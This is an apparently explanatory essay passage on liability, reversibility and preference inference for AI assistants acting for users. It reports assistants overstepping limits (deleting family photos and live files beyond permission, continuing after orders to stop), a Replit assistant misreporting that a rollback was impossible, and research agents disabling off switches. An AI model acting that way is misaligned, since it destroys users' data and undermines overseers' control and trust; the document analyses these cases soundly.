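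Suppose instead that the user's web address registration expires at midnight, while the user is on a flight with no internet. The assistant sends a message at 8 p.m., gets no answer, and pays €15 for the renewal at 11:50 p.m. It has used the only opportunity it had, and the user would otherwise lose the address. Tidying, by contrast, is merely useful, and Jansen says that on the emergency-based view of the doctrine, nobody has to put up with interventions of that kind.

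Jansen criticizes the model rules, partly because they treat rescue as the standard case. Most European systems let the person whose affairs were interfered with claim against the intervener whether or not the intervention was justified, and that person needs this protection most when the intervener acted selfishly. Under the model rules, by contrast, an unjustified intervener loses the benefits but may also escape the special duties. An AI assistant's provider should not be better off because its product failed to ask.

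### Contracts made by an assistant

The main US statute on automated deals, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), is older than any of these products. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it as a model law for states, and every state except New York has enacted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. The official comments treat such an agent as the user's tool, despite its name.

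Under Section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. According to the comments, the intention that a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". So if Yeh's assistant books through a restaurant's website, he cannot get out of the booking just by pointing out that no human agreed to it.

Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated order form, and the form gives no chance to correct the number, the shopper can avoid being bound by the order by promptly telling the shop, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. But this covers only an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's program. If the shopper's assistant turns 100 into 1,000, the comments call that a system error and leave it mainly to the general law of mistake.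 That law is less generous, and relief often depends on whether the seller had reason to notice the error.

A shop can also avoid section 10 by showing a confirmation screen. That exception made sense when a person would read the screen, but an assistant may click through it, so the user gets neither the warning nor the right to cancel.

The Act has limits that help users. It applies only to business, commercial and governmental dealings, so it does not cover the deleted letters. It leaves the rest of contract law in place and does not determine what a provider owes its user. The drafters also foresaw programs that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and said courts could interpret the definition accordingly. A court could use that comment to treat an assistant's overreach differently from a fault in a simple ordering program.

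Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The state law barring this defence applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so a user whose assistant harms a stranger cannot use that argument either.

### European and British rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even without carelessness. Harm includes the destruction of data that the owner does not use professionally, so a user could bring a claim over the loss of private emails. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

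The claim would be hard to win because the user would have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If the user can restore the emails at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. National law decides whether sentimental value counts. The directive does not cover purely financial losses such as Yeh's fee. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault.

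The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The Commission pointed out that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, and was concerned that nobody would be responsible for some harms. It raised legal personality for some systems as a possible answer but did not recommend it. Legal personality would not help Yeh much unless the assistant also had money or insurance.

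Payments have stronger protection. Under EU and UK rules, banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise, minus up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. Customers can lose this protection if they act fraudulently or with gross negligence. The rules were not written for cases where a customer's own assistant goes beyond its instructions. A dispute over such a payment would probably depend on whether the customer had consented to it, and on whether giving the assistant the password was grossly negligent.

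### The banks' terms of autumn 2026

A bank can block an assistant even when the customer has authorised it to move money. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that, within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not allow outside assistants to act inside customer accounts. Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move client money. JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow customers to share read-only data, such as balances, through approved connections.

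Wells Fargo changed its terms, effective 24 November, instead of banning outside assistants. Its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to Gil's *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (2026), the agreement itself treats the assistant's transactions as authorised even when the assistant exceeds the authority the customer meant to give, except where the law provides otherwise.

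The Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must also revoke an assistant's permission in time, keep evidence that they did and show it if the bank asks, and that they remain responsible until the bank has been told. The bank explains that customers can grant and revoke permission outside its systems, where it cannot see them do it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that the assistant received an order to stop but carried on. Yue's screenshots show this happening with email.

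The previous version of the agreement, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already had a similar rule on exceeding authority for people whom a customer lets into an account. It counted their transactions as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend". The bank offered tools to limit what these people could do, such as view-only access, but an assistant that logs in with the customer's own password has the customer's full powers.

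The US federal rule Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a consumer gives another person a card or password and that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is generally liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. A bank can plausibly argue that the same should apply to an AI assistant.

Regulation E limits what a bank's terms can do, because consumers cannot sign away its protection. Consumers are asked to notify the bank, but their protection does not depend on proving that a program received an order to stop. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi's new terms leave customers responsible even if someone hacks the assistant, and Citizens and PNC have made similar changes. But a bank would have a harder time calling a hacker's transfer authorised, because the customer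 gave the password to the assistant, not the hacker.

JPMorgan's terms ban outside assistants from logging in and put the risk on customers who let them in anyway. The National Law Review reports that, under an agreement effective from January 2027, such a customer authorises everything the assistant does.

### Should users bear the loss?

The argument for making users bear the loss is strongest when the bank would otherwise bear it. The bank's systems can't distinguish an assistant using the customer's password from the customer. If the customer asked the assistant to compare savings accounts and it transferred money instead, the bank doesn't know that. The customer chose the assistant, gave it the password and hoped to benefit. If banks paid for assistants' mistakes, they would recover the money from all their customers, including those who had never connected an assistant to an account.

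Banks also have a financial reason to discourage assistants. The National Law Review cites a warning that assistants could move household money from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%, and an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. That is a reason to be careful about accepting banks' account of what safety requires, though their security concerns may still be valid.

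The case against making users bear the loss is that they have little control over the behaviour they would be paying for. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University quoted by Realtid, says consumers approve goals rather than every click. They can't inspect or repair the model, and they may learn of a mistake long after it happened. Vogel cites a security firm's record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. The record isn't limited to personal assistants or bank accounts, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly a bank customer would notice a mistake.

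Citi's own policy supports the idea that whoever controls the assistant should pay. TechRadar reports that customers face no extra liability when something goes wrong with the bank's own AI tools. Citi can test and correct those tools but not Muse, so by that reasoning Meta should pay for Muse's overreach. The provider sees failures across all its users and can fix the cause for everyone, but it has less reason to spend money on fixes if each user absorbs the loss.

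Providers can object that they would end up paying for every purchase a user came to regret. They might respond by raising prices or making assistants ask about everything. Making providers pay only when an assistant exceeds its authority would meet much of this objection. A user who says "buy the cheapest flight" and dislikes the departure time should bear the cost, since the assistant did what the user asked. If the user says "find" and the assistant buys, the provider should pay. This rule requires a reliable record of what the user asked for and what the assistant did. Vogel writes that when EqualAI took executives through a simulated crisis, the records were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done. The rule also does little for users of OpenClaw, who run the software on their own machines and may have no company to claim against.

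Banks could make such disputes rarer by letting assistants log in with their own credentials. David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, wants banks to support assistants that act at a customer's direction, and sees read-only access as a sensible interim step. Blaze Media (2026) quotes him citing the American Express connection in Muse, through which customers can grant, limit and revoke access. A bank that could see those limits would have little excuse for allowing a payment beyond them. It could also cut off an assistant that ignored the customer's order to stop.

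## Which actions can be undone

A dispute over who should bear the loss from an assistant's action matters less when the action is easy to undo. People therefore often argue that assistants can act first and have users check the results afterwards if the action is reversible. But the same delete command can merely inconvenience one user while seriously harming another.

### Sorting common actions

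An action is reversible if someone can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can do that but a further action, such as a refund or a correction, can partly make up for its effects. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

Researchers in classical AI planning, where a program searches for a series of steps that leads to a goal, use a similar definition. According to *POLAR* (2026), they call an action reversible if further actions can restore the state before it. This works well when the program has a complete description of the world, but a mailbox describes very little of the user's world. If an assistant deletes a party invitation and the user restores it the day after the party, the mailbox is as it was, but the user has still missed the party.

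| Action | Usual class | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving a message | Reversible | Very little, if the user knows where to look |
| Moving a message to a trash folder with a 30-day window | Reversible for 30 days, then irreversible | Someone empties the trash early, or a copy exists elsewhere |
| Deleting a message permanently | Irreversible | A backup exists, or the sender still has a copy |
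| Sending an email | Compensable, by a correction or an apology | The email contains a secret |
| Making a payment | Compensable, by a refund | The recipient refuses or disappears |
| Disclosing a home address | Irreversible | The recipient has not read it yet |

Gmail's "Undo Send" works by holding the email back for up to 30 seconds. Nothing has left when the user clicks it, so it doesn't contradict the table. Payments are only compensable because refunds are often incomplete or slow. Yeh could get out of the dinner Instinct had booked for him, but it cost him $200. Even if Robb had deleted the Marketplace message with his address, the buyer would still have known where he lived.

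Actions that only read can still need an undo when they involve personal data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts read-only actions in a class of their own because they do not change the world outside the assistant, but the assistant can keep copies of what it reads. After Instinct read Claire Vo's mail, it held copies that she could not remove by disconnecting her account.

Developers can sort actions in advance and set rules for each class. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy must explicitly authorise any action that nobody can compensate for before software carries it out. This is a sensible default, but the right class for an action often depends on facts about the user that no general policy contains.

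### Copies, timing and other people

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, it told him that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he restored everything from the version history in Dropbox, his online file storage service. Baude could recover his files because Dropbox, rather than the assistant, had kept older versions, and because the assistant promptly told him what was missing.

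Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a deletion that went round the usual safeguards. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete temporary Office files only. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, by running terminal commands. Such commands normally erase a file without moving it to the trash first, so a user who is relying on the trash folder may find it empty. (Docker sells software for isolating coding assistants and has an interest in horror stories.)

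Whether a deleted file can be recovered also depends on the type of disk. A hard disk usually leaves the file's data in place until something overwrites it, so recovery software can often find it. A solid-state drive may erase the data soon after the deletion. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, describes a user whose drive erased the data within the four minutes an assistant's deletion script was running. Recovery tools could still list the filenames, but the files contained only zeros.

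Other people can make an action irreversible by responding to it. Suppose an assistant declines an invitation to a job interview, and the user notices an hour later and accepts. The calendar entry is back, but the employer may have given the slot to someone else. The same problem can arise when two assistants work in the same folder, because undoing one assistant's changes may break whatever the other has built on them.

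An assistant can also be wrong about what is reversible. In July 2025, an assistant on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him that he could not roll back the deletion. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. This kind of error is harmless if the user does not believe it. An assistant that wrongly assumed a rollback would work could do much more damage.

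### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, destroyed a developer's files and the data needed to restore them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* bases its account on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair his software for analysing historical stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten of its eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the files for testing.

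The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. The proper way to remove a junction deletes only the pointer, but the assistant's cleanup followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. It removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. Only about 7,300 of them should have been deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

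Developers usually recover from such accidents with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Git stores the contents of the files in an object database and keeps a list of the current files in an index. By default, both are in a hidden folder inside the project. The cleanup destroyed the object database but left the index intact, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but had no contents to restore.

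Other Reddit users blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub. They were right that a remote copy would have let him recover his files, but he had also told the assistant not to touch the live files. Before the accident, anyone checking whether the deletion could be undone would have found a working version history and said yes. The history was useless because the assistant's commands could delete it too. A backup protects against an assistant's mistakes only if the assistant cannot delete it. Dropbox protected Baude because his assistant could delete the files on his computer but not the older versions on Dropbox's servers.

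The number of files involved is a poor measure of the damage. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, the blogger spikelab found that Git was no longer tracking 876 files and had only seven left in its records, but the files were still on the disk and the history was intact.

The evidence for the 48,000-file case is a single post, which the trade press repeated without adding anything. Some similar accidents are better documented, and others worse. Willison (2025) quotes the command that deleted most of a user's Mac. It listed three harmless folder names and then a stray "~/", the shorthand for the user's entire home directory. On OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, users blame the company's coding assistant for several losses. One says that a friend's Documents folder emptied on the day of installation, although nobody had given the assistant full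 access. These reports are unverified and cannot show how often such losses happen.

An assistant can delete data before the user has time to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also mentions an assistant that in April deleted a company's database in nine seconds. At that speed a stop button is not much use, so the user depends on being able to restore the data afterwards.

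### What a mistaken move to the trash costs

Suppose that losing a particular message for good would cost the user 1,000, in whatever units of money or regret. Recovering it from the trash costs 5 in time and trouble. The user notices a mistake before the window closes 95% of the time. If the assistant moves this message to the trash by mistake, the average cost is:

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 5 = 50 + 4.75 = 54.75

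Someone who calls the move reversible is probably thinking of the recovery cost of 5, but the average cost of a mistake is about eleven times that. Nearly all of it comes from the one case in twenty where the user notices too late. A restore button that cut the recovery cost to zero would save only 4.75 per mistake. Raising the chance that the user notices in time from 95% to 99% would lower the average cost to 14.95, a saving of almost 40.

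For the former partner's messages, 95% is far too high an estimate of the chance that the user will notice a mistake. The user has not opened them in three years and is unlikely to look for them in the next 30 days. If the chance of noticing is 5%, the average loss from a mistake is 950.25, and moving the messages to the trash folder is hardly better than deleting them permanently. The user's neglect of the messages might suggest that they would not be missed, but it also makes the user unlikely to catch a mistake.

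Deleted newsletters are just as likely to go unnoticed, but this hardly matters. If losing a newsletter is a harm of 1 and the effort of recovering it is a harm of 5, even a user who notices the loss won't recover it, so the mistake does a harm of 1 with or without a trash folder.

These figures all assume that the mistake has already happened. If one user in ten wants to keep the former partner's messages, the expected loss from moving them to the trash is about 95 per user at the lower rate of noticing. Having a dozen fewer messages in the inbox is unlikely to outweigh that. The assistant could make the user more likely to notice by saying that it had moved twelve messages from a named person to the trash and giving the date the mail service would erase them.

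### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out the case for postponing irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when people may later learn that it was worth more untouched. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves the option to build later, which favours waiting even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

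The same example works with a message instead of land. Suppose that deleting the message yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.1 probability that the user will need it, in which case having deleted it causes a loss of 20. The user learns between the two periods whether the message is needed.

- Deleting now yields 2 and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it nets 0.
- Keeping the message forever nets 0.
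- Keeping it for the first period and then deciding nets 0.9. The user gives up the first period's benefit, then deletes the message in the 90% of cases where it proves useless and gains 1.

An assistant that compared only the first two choices would find them tied. The third choice beats both by 0.9. This difference is the option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Option value can also change which choice is best. If the benefit were 1.5 per period, deleting now would net 1, keeping forever would still net 0, and waiting would net 1.35, so deletion would look best only if the assistant ignored waiting.

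Waiting is worth something only if the user or the assistant learns something in the meantime. With no new information, deleting in the second period gains 1 but carries an expected loss of 2, so it is better to keep the message, which nets 0. An assistant that leaves the messages alone for years and never finds out whether the user wants them gets no option value from waiting. The information also has to arrive while the deletion can still be undone. A 30-day trash window is too short to help a user who will need the messages in six months for a dispute over money.

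If the benefit comes from having a tidy inbox, archiving does better than all three choices. The user gets a benefit of 1 in each period, for a total of 2, and can still find the message if needed. Deletion is worth considering only when the user wants something archiving cannot give, such as more storage or knowing that the messages no longer exist.

### Penalties for lasting effects

Some AI researchers have tried to make machines keep options open without telling them which options matter. Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score that the designers define. Designers can forget to include something that matters in the score. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way unless the score also penalizes breaking it.

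Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. They use a penalty and not a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. At each step the program receives

reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the program has departed from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

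d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here R(s; x) is how easily the program can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the program is already at x, lower the more steps it takes to get there, and 0 if the program can never reach it. For each of the |S| states, the formula measures how much harder that state has become to reach, counting it as 0 if it has become easier, and then averages the results.

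The program's behavior depends on the baseline against which changes are measured. If the baseline is the state at the start, the program has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, it took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the program never acted, the program may undo its own useful work. One program earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the program had not acted. The researchers avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step.

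These tests used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares. The exact measure is impractical for anything much larger because it compares all pairs of states. The baseline can also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a driving program that does nothing for a moment will crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty by comparison.

A further difficulty is that the penalty can shrink with each irreversible action, regardless of the value of what is lost. In a mailbox where the only possible changes are permanent deletions, deleting the first message rules out every state that contains it, which is half of all the states. If states count only as reachable or not, regardless of the number of steps, the penalty is 1/2. The second deletion rules out half of the remaining states, for a penalty of 1/4, and the penalty for the third is 1/8. An assistant that has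 already deleted four hundred newsletters would incur practically no penalty for deleting a dozen irreplaceable letters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, with weights learned from people. That would help, but it requires knowing what users value, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure something different: how much an action changes the program's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designers choose these auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

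Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the program could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The program's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the original reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the program's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many different goals, probably including the one that the designers should have specified. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a program could disable its own off switch for free, since staying on helps with almost any goal.

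Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds, and theirs gave the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with the older baseline, failed in two, disabling an off switch in one and putting the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expect that relative reachability would also pass with the same choices. Perhaps most surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

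A simpler version, which learned without a model of its environment, still disabled the off switch because it looked only one step ahead and the effect of disabling the switch came later. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at that setting it never completes a task that ends when it reaches its goal.

Turner and other colleagues later applied the method to a more complex game, using just one random auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q values with scores of any kind and adjusts λ as the program runs. Its conformal methods, statistical techniques that tune a threshold to keep errors below a chosen rate, give a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For a mail assistant, such a guarantee would be only as reliable as the reports of undesirable outcomes, and users don't report deletions they haven't noticed.

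Both original measures also track what the program can still do, rather than what the user can do. An assistant that deleted the former partner's messages after saving a private copy could still restore them. The user, who does not know about the copy, would be no better off than if it did not exist.

### How software undoes an action

More directly, programmers can record enough information to put things back. The simplest method is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state to which the software can return. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe a mail store they built for system administrators, which logged what users did. After a mistake, an administrator could rewind the store, repair the problem, and replay the users' later actions so that they did not lose their work. The log slowed the system only a little, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of it. But a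 repair could change a message that a user had already read, so the software also had to track such inconsistencies and compensate for them.

A checkpoint cannot restore anything on somebody else's computer. Sagas, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, deal with this by dividing a long job into steps and pairing each step with a compensating transaction that counteracts it. Suppose an assistant books a flight and a hotel for a conference, then discovers that the conference is full. The software works backwards through the completed steps, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The user gets most of the money back but may have to pay cancellation fees.

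In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe software that carries out a model's actions and is designed around the ability to undo them. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed command. For each action, the software looks for a matching undo action in a table. If it finds none, a language model writes one, and the software records whether it worked. The designers accept that the model may be wrong once for each kind of action, but even one mistake can be permanent if the action deletes the only copy of a letter. Developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the assistant to the actions listed there.

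GoEx can also save a local copy of an email before deleting it, which would make even a permanent deletion reversible. Where undo is impossible, as with sent email, Patil and colleagues limit the damage instead, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it. Less convincingly, they give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, although a colleague may have read it by then. They also do not report how often the model's undo actions work.

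*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI programs that repairs faults in cloud computing services. The system scores the severity of a fault from alarms, broken service commitments and lost capacity. It then saves the current state, tries a repair of at most 20 commands, and measures the severity again. If the severity has risen, an undo program reverses the commands in order. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The system rejects actions that it cannot undo or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup volume instead.

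STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier systems on two sets of test problems. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to undo, which let the system try a risky repair, reverse it and try another. This is good evidence that undo can make an AI system more useful as well as safer, at least in settings like cloud services, where an alarm signals that something is wrong. A mailbox has no alarm for a missing sentimental letter. STRATUS's safety guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system during a repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when a repair involves outside services.

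Restoring a checkpoint can cause harm outside the system. Suppose an assistant pays a bill, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The restored state doesn't show the payment, so the assistant pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that exploited checkpoint-and-restore features in five software frameworks to produce double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding. The usual remedy is to record outside actions where the restore does not erase them, and to give each payment a unique label so that the bank can ignore a repeat.

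Newer systems each cover part of the problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the assistant's context and working environment together, so that the assistant does not act as if its files were still in the later state, and keeps notes on the failed attempt. Planarian, a system covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, takes a snapshot of local data. For remote changes it runs compensating actions, which help only if they exist and succeed. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user reverse changes to an assistant's memory by asking in ordinary language, but does not try to reverse the assistant's actions in other services. For example, if the memory held the only note that an email had been sent, rolling it back would delete the note without recalling the email.

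Most systems have no rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on assistants with lasting memory, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback for outside effects such as payments and deletions was even rarer.

### Does easy undo encourage carelessness?

One objection is that people take less care when they can easily undo mistakes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more recklessly. Similarly, developers who can rely on a trash folder may let an assistant delete more on weaker evidence, and users may stop reading what they approve. Habits formed while archiving newsletters may carry over to sending emails, which nobody can take back.

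The effect is plausible, but in the earlier example it would have to be very large to leave users worse off with a trash folder than without one. A mistaken permanent deletion there causes a loss of 1,000, and a mistaken move to the trash causes an average loss of 54.75, so the assistant would have to make more than eighteen times as many mistakes with the trash folder as without it.

The reply is weaker if carelessness also makes users less likely to notice mistakes. If users who trust the trash folder stop checking and notice only half the time, the average loss per mistake is 502.50, and doubling the number of mistakes cancels the benefit. For the former partner's messages, where the chance of noticing is 5%, about 5% more mistakes would cancel it. The objection is therefore strongest where users are least likely to look, and in those cases a developer should not treat the trash folder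 as a reason to let the assistant act more freely.

Undo is worth keeping because even careful users make mistakes. A developer can offer it without loosening the limits on what the assistant may delete. Yue told her assistant to wait, and it would have been just as obliged to do so if every email had been recoverable.

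## How an assistant infers preferences the user never stated

An inferred preference is one that the user never stated but that an assistant attributes to them from their behaviour, history or context. For example, whether an assistant should risk moving a former partner's messages to the trash depends partly on how likely the user is to want them, which the assistant has to estimate from such evidence if the user has never said.

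Every assistant has to infer some preferences. Someone who types "tidy my inbox" expects the assistant to leave tomorrow's boarding pass alone and would be annoyed to have to say so. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that stated preferences are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently rely on behaviour as well.

### What an assistant can learn from

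A user who has archived every receipt for a year probably wants the next receipt archived too. Edits can be more informative than a choice like this, because they show what the user wanted in place of what the assistant offered. If the user deletes "I hope this finds you well" from ten drafts in a row, they almost certainly want it left out of the eleventh. Unread mail is weaker evidence, because people leave mail unread for many different reasons.

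An assistant can infer preferences from remarks in stored conversations that the user made for another purpose. For example, someone who asked in March how to scan a grandmother's letters may not want personal mail deleted in June. The assistant can also use evidence about other people, and it may have little other evidence for a new user. Collaborative filtering, a common method for recommending films and products, predicts one person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly before.

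Xu and colleagues distinguish preferences about manner, such as tone, which are often stable across tasks, from preferences about particular subjects, which vary more with context. An assistant that learns a user likes short emails can apply this almost everywhere, but if it learns that the user deletes a shop's newsletters, it still knows very little about what to do with the school's newsletters.

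### From stored history to a tool call

Developers usually personalise an assistant by changing the text the model receives, not by training a separate model for each user. Suppose a user has deleted thirty shop newsletters over several months. The software, often with the help of a language model, writes a note such as "prefers to delete old promotional mail" and stores it. Weeks later the user types "tidy my inbox". The software turns the request and each stored note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It picks the notes closest to the request and adds them to the model's input. The model processes the request and the notes together, and may output a tool call that moves four hundred newsletters to the trash.

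Much of the inference happens when the software writes a note about the user's preferences. For example, if a user deletes thirty shop newsletters, the software might record a general preference about promotional mail. The model that later produces the tool call may receive only the note, with no indication of how strong the evidence for it was.

Retrieving similar text works better for preferences the user has stated than for implicit ones. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow preferences from long conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, retrieving the most similar passages instead of supplying the whole history raised accuracy from 31.7% to 47.8% on stated preferences, but only from 30.8% to 32.4% on implicit ones. With another small model, retrieval slightly lowered accuracy on implicit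 preferences.

Ke and colleagues explain that ordinary retrieval scores each passage separately and so misses clues scattered over several conversations. For example, the question about scanning letters does not mention an inbox, so the software is unlikely to retrieve it when asked to tidy one. Their system links related passages each time it receives a request. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 72.3% across four tests, against 61.1% for the best competing system. However, its designers ran the comparison themselves, and they used models much smaller than those behind most commercial assistants.

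### What the state of the world shows

People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so the surroundings are evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a purple door. Its owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase in the way. The robot can still infer that she wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it, which would be unlikely if she didn't care.

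The robot never sees what Alice did. It sees only s₀, the state of the room when it starts work. The algorithm considers many possible reward functions, each a set of weights θ for how much Alice values different features of the room. For each θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

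It then picks the θ that makes the present state most likely. This assumes that Alice nearly always takes the better of two actions when one is much better, and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties for side effects, one of them relative reachability. In one test, the robot had no instructions, but two apples lay in a basket near some apple trees. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples, so it picked more, whereas with either penalty it picked none. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it put in the last battery. With either penalty, using the battery counted as a side effect to avoid, so the robot let the train stop unless its instructions had mentioned the train.

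The method failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. The vase's survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it, while both penalties protected it.

A user's inbox still holds twelve messages from a former partner, which the user could have deleted at any time. If the user clears out old mail every month but has left these alone, their survival suggests that the user wants them. If the user never scrolls back further than last week, their survival shows nothing. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" illustrates the same difference with an intact vase, which is evidence of what Alice wants if it stood in her path but not if it stood far away. The robot treated the lack of evidence about the distant vase as indifference, and a designer should not copy that.

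Inferring preferences from a mailbox is also harder than the tests suggest. Shah and colleagues gave the robot full knowledge of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features. Without such knowledge, it is hard to tell what people caused. For example, either the user or an automatic filter may have archived a message. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extends the method by simulating backwards from the observed state. It concludes that this kind of evidence can reduce human supervision but not completely replace it.

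### Twenty unread newsletters

Suppose a user has left twenty issues of a newsletter unread. The user may not want it, may have had no time for it, or may keep it to search when a question comes up. To begin with, consider only "unwanted" and "kept for reference", and suppose the assistant starts out treating them as equally likely. If the newsletter is unwanted, the chance that all twenty issues stay unread is 0.9. If the user keeps it for reference, the chance is 0.6. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an explanation after new evidence, gives the probability that the newsletter is unwanted:

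(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

Twenty unread issues of a newsletter raise the probability that the user doesn't want it only from 50% to 60%, because someone who keeps it for reference would probably leave them unread too.

The conclusion is even weaker if the assistant considers that the user may be too busy to read the newsletter. Suppose "unwanted" keeps its initial probability of 0.5, "kept for reference" and "no time" get 0.25 each, and a user with no time would leave all twenty issues unread with probability 0.9. The probability that the newsletter is unwanted is then 0.45 / 0.825, or about 55%.

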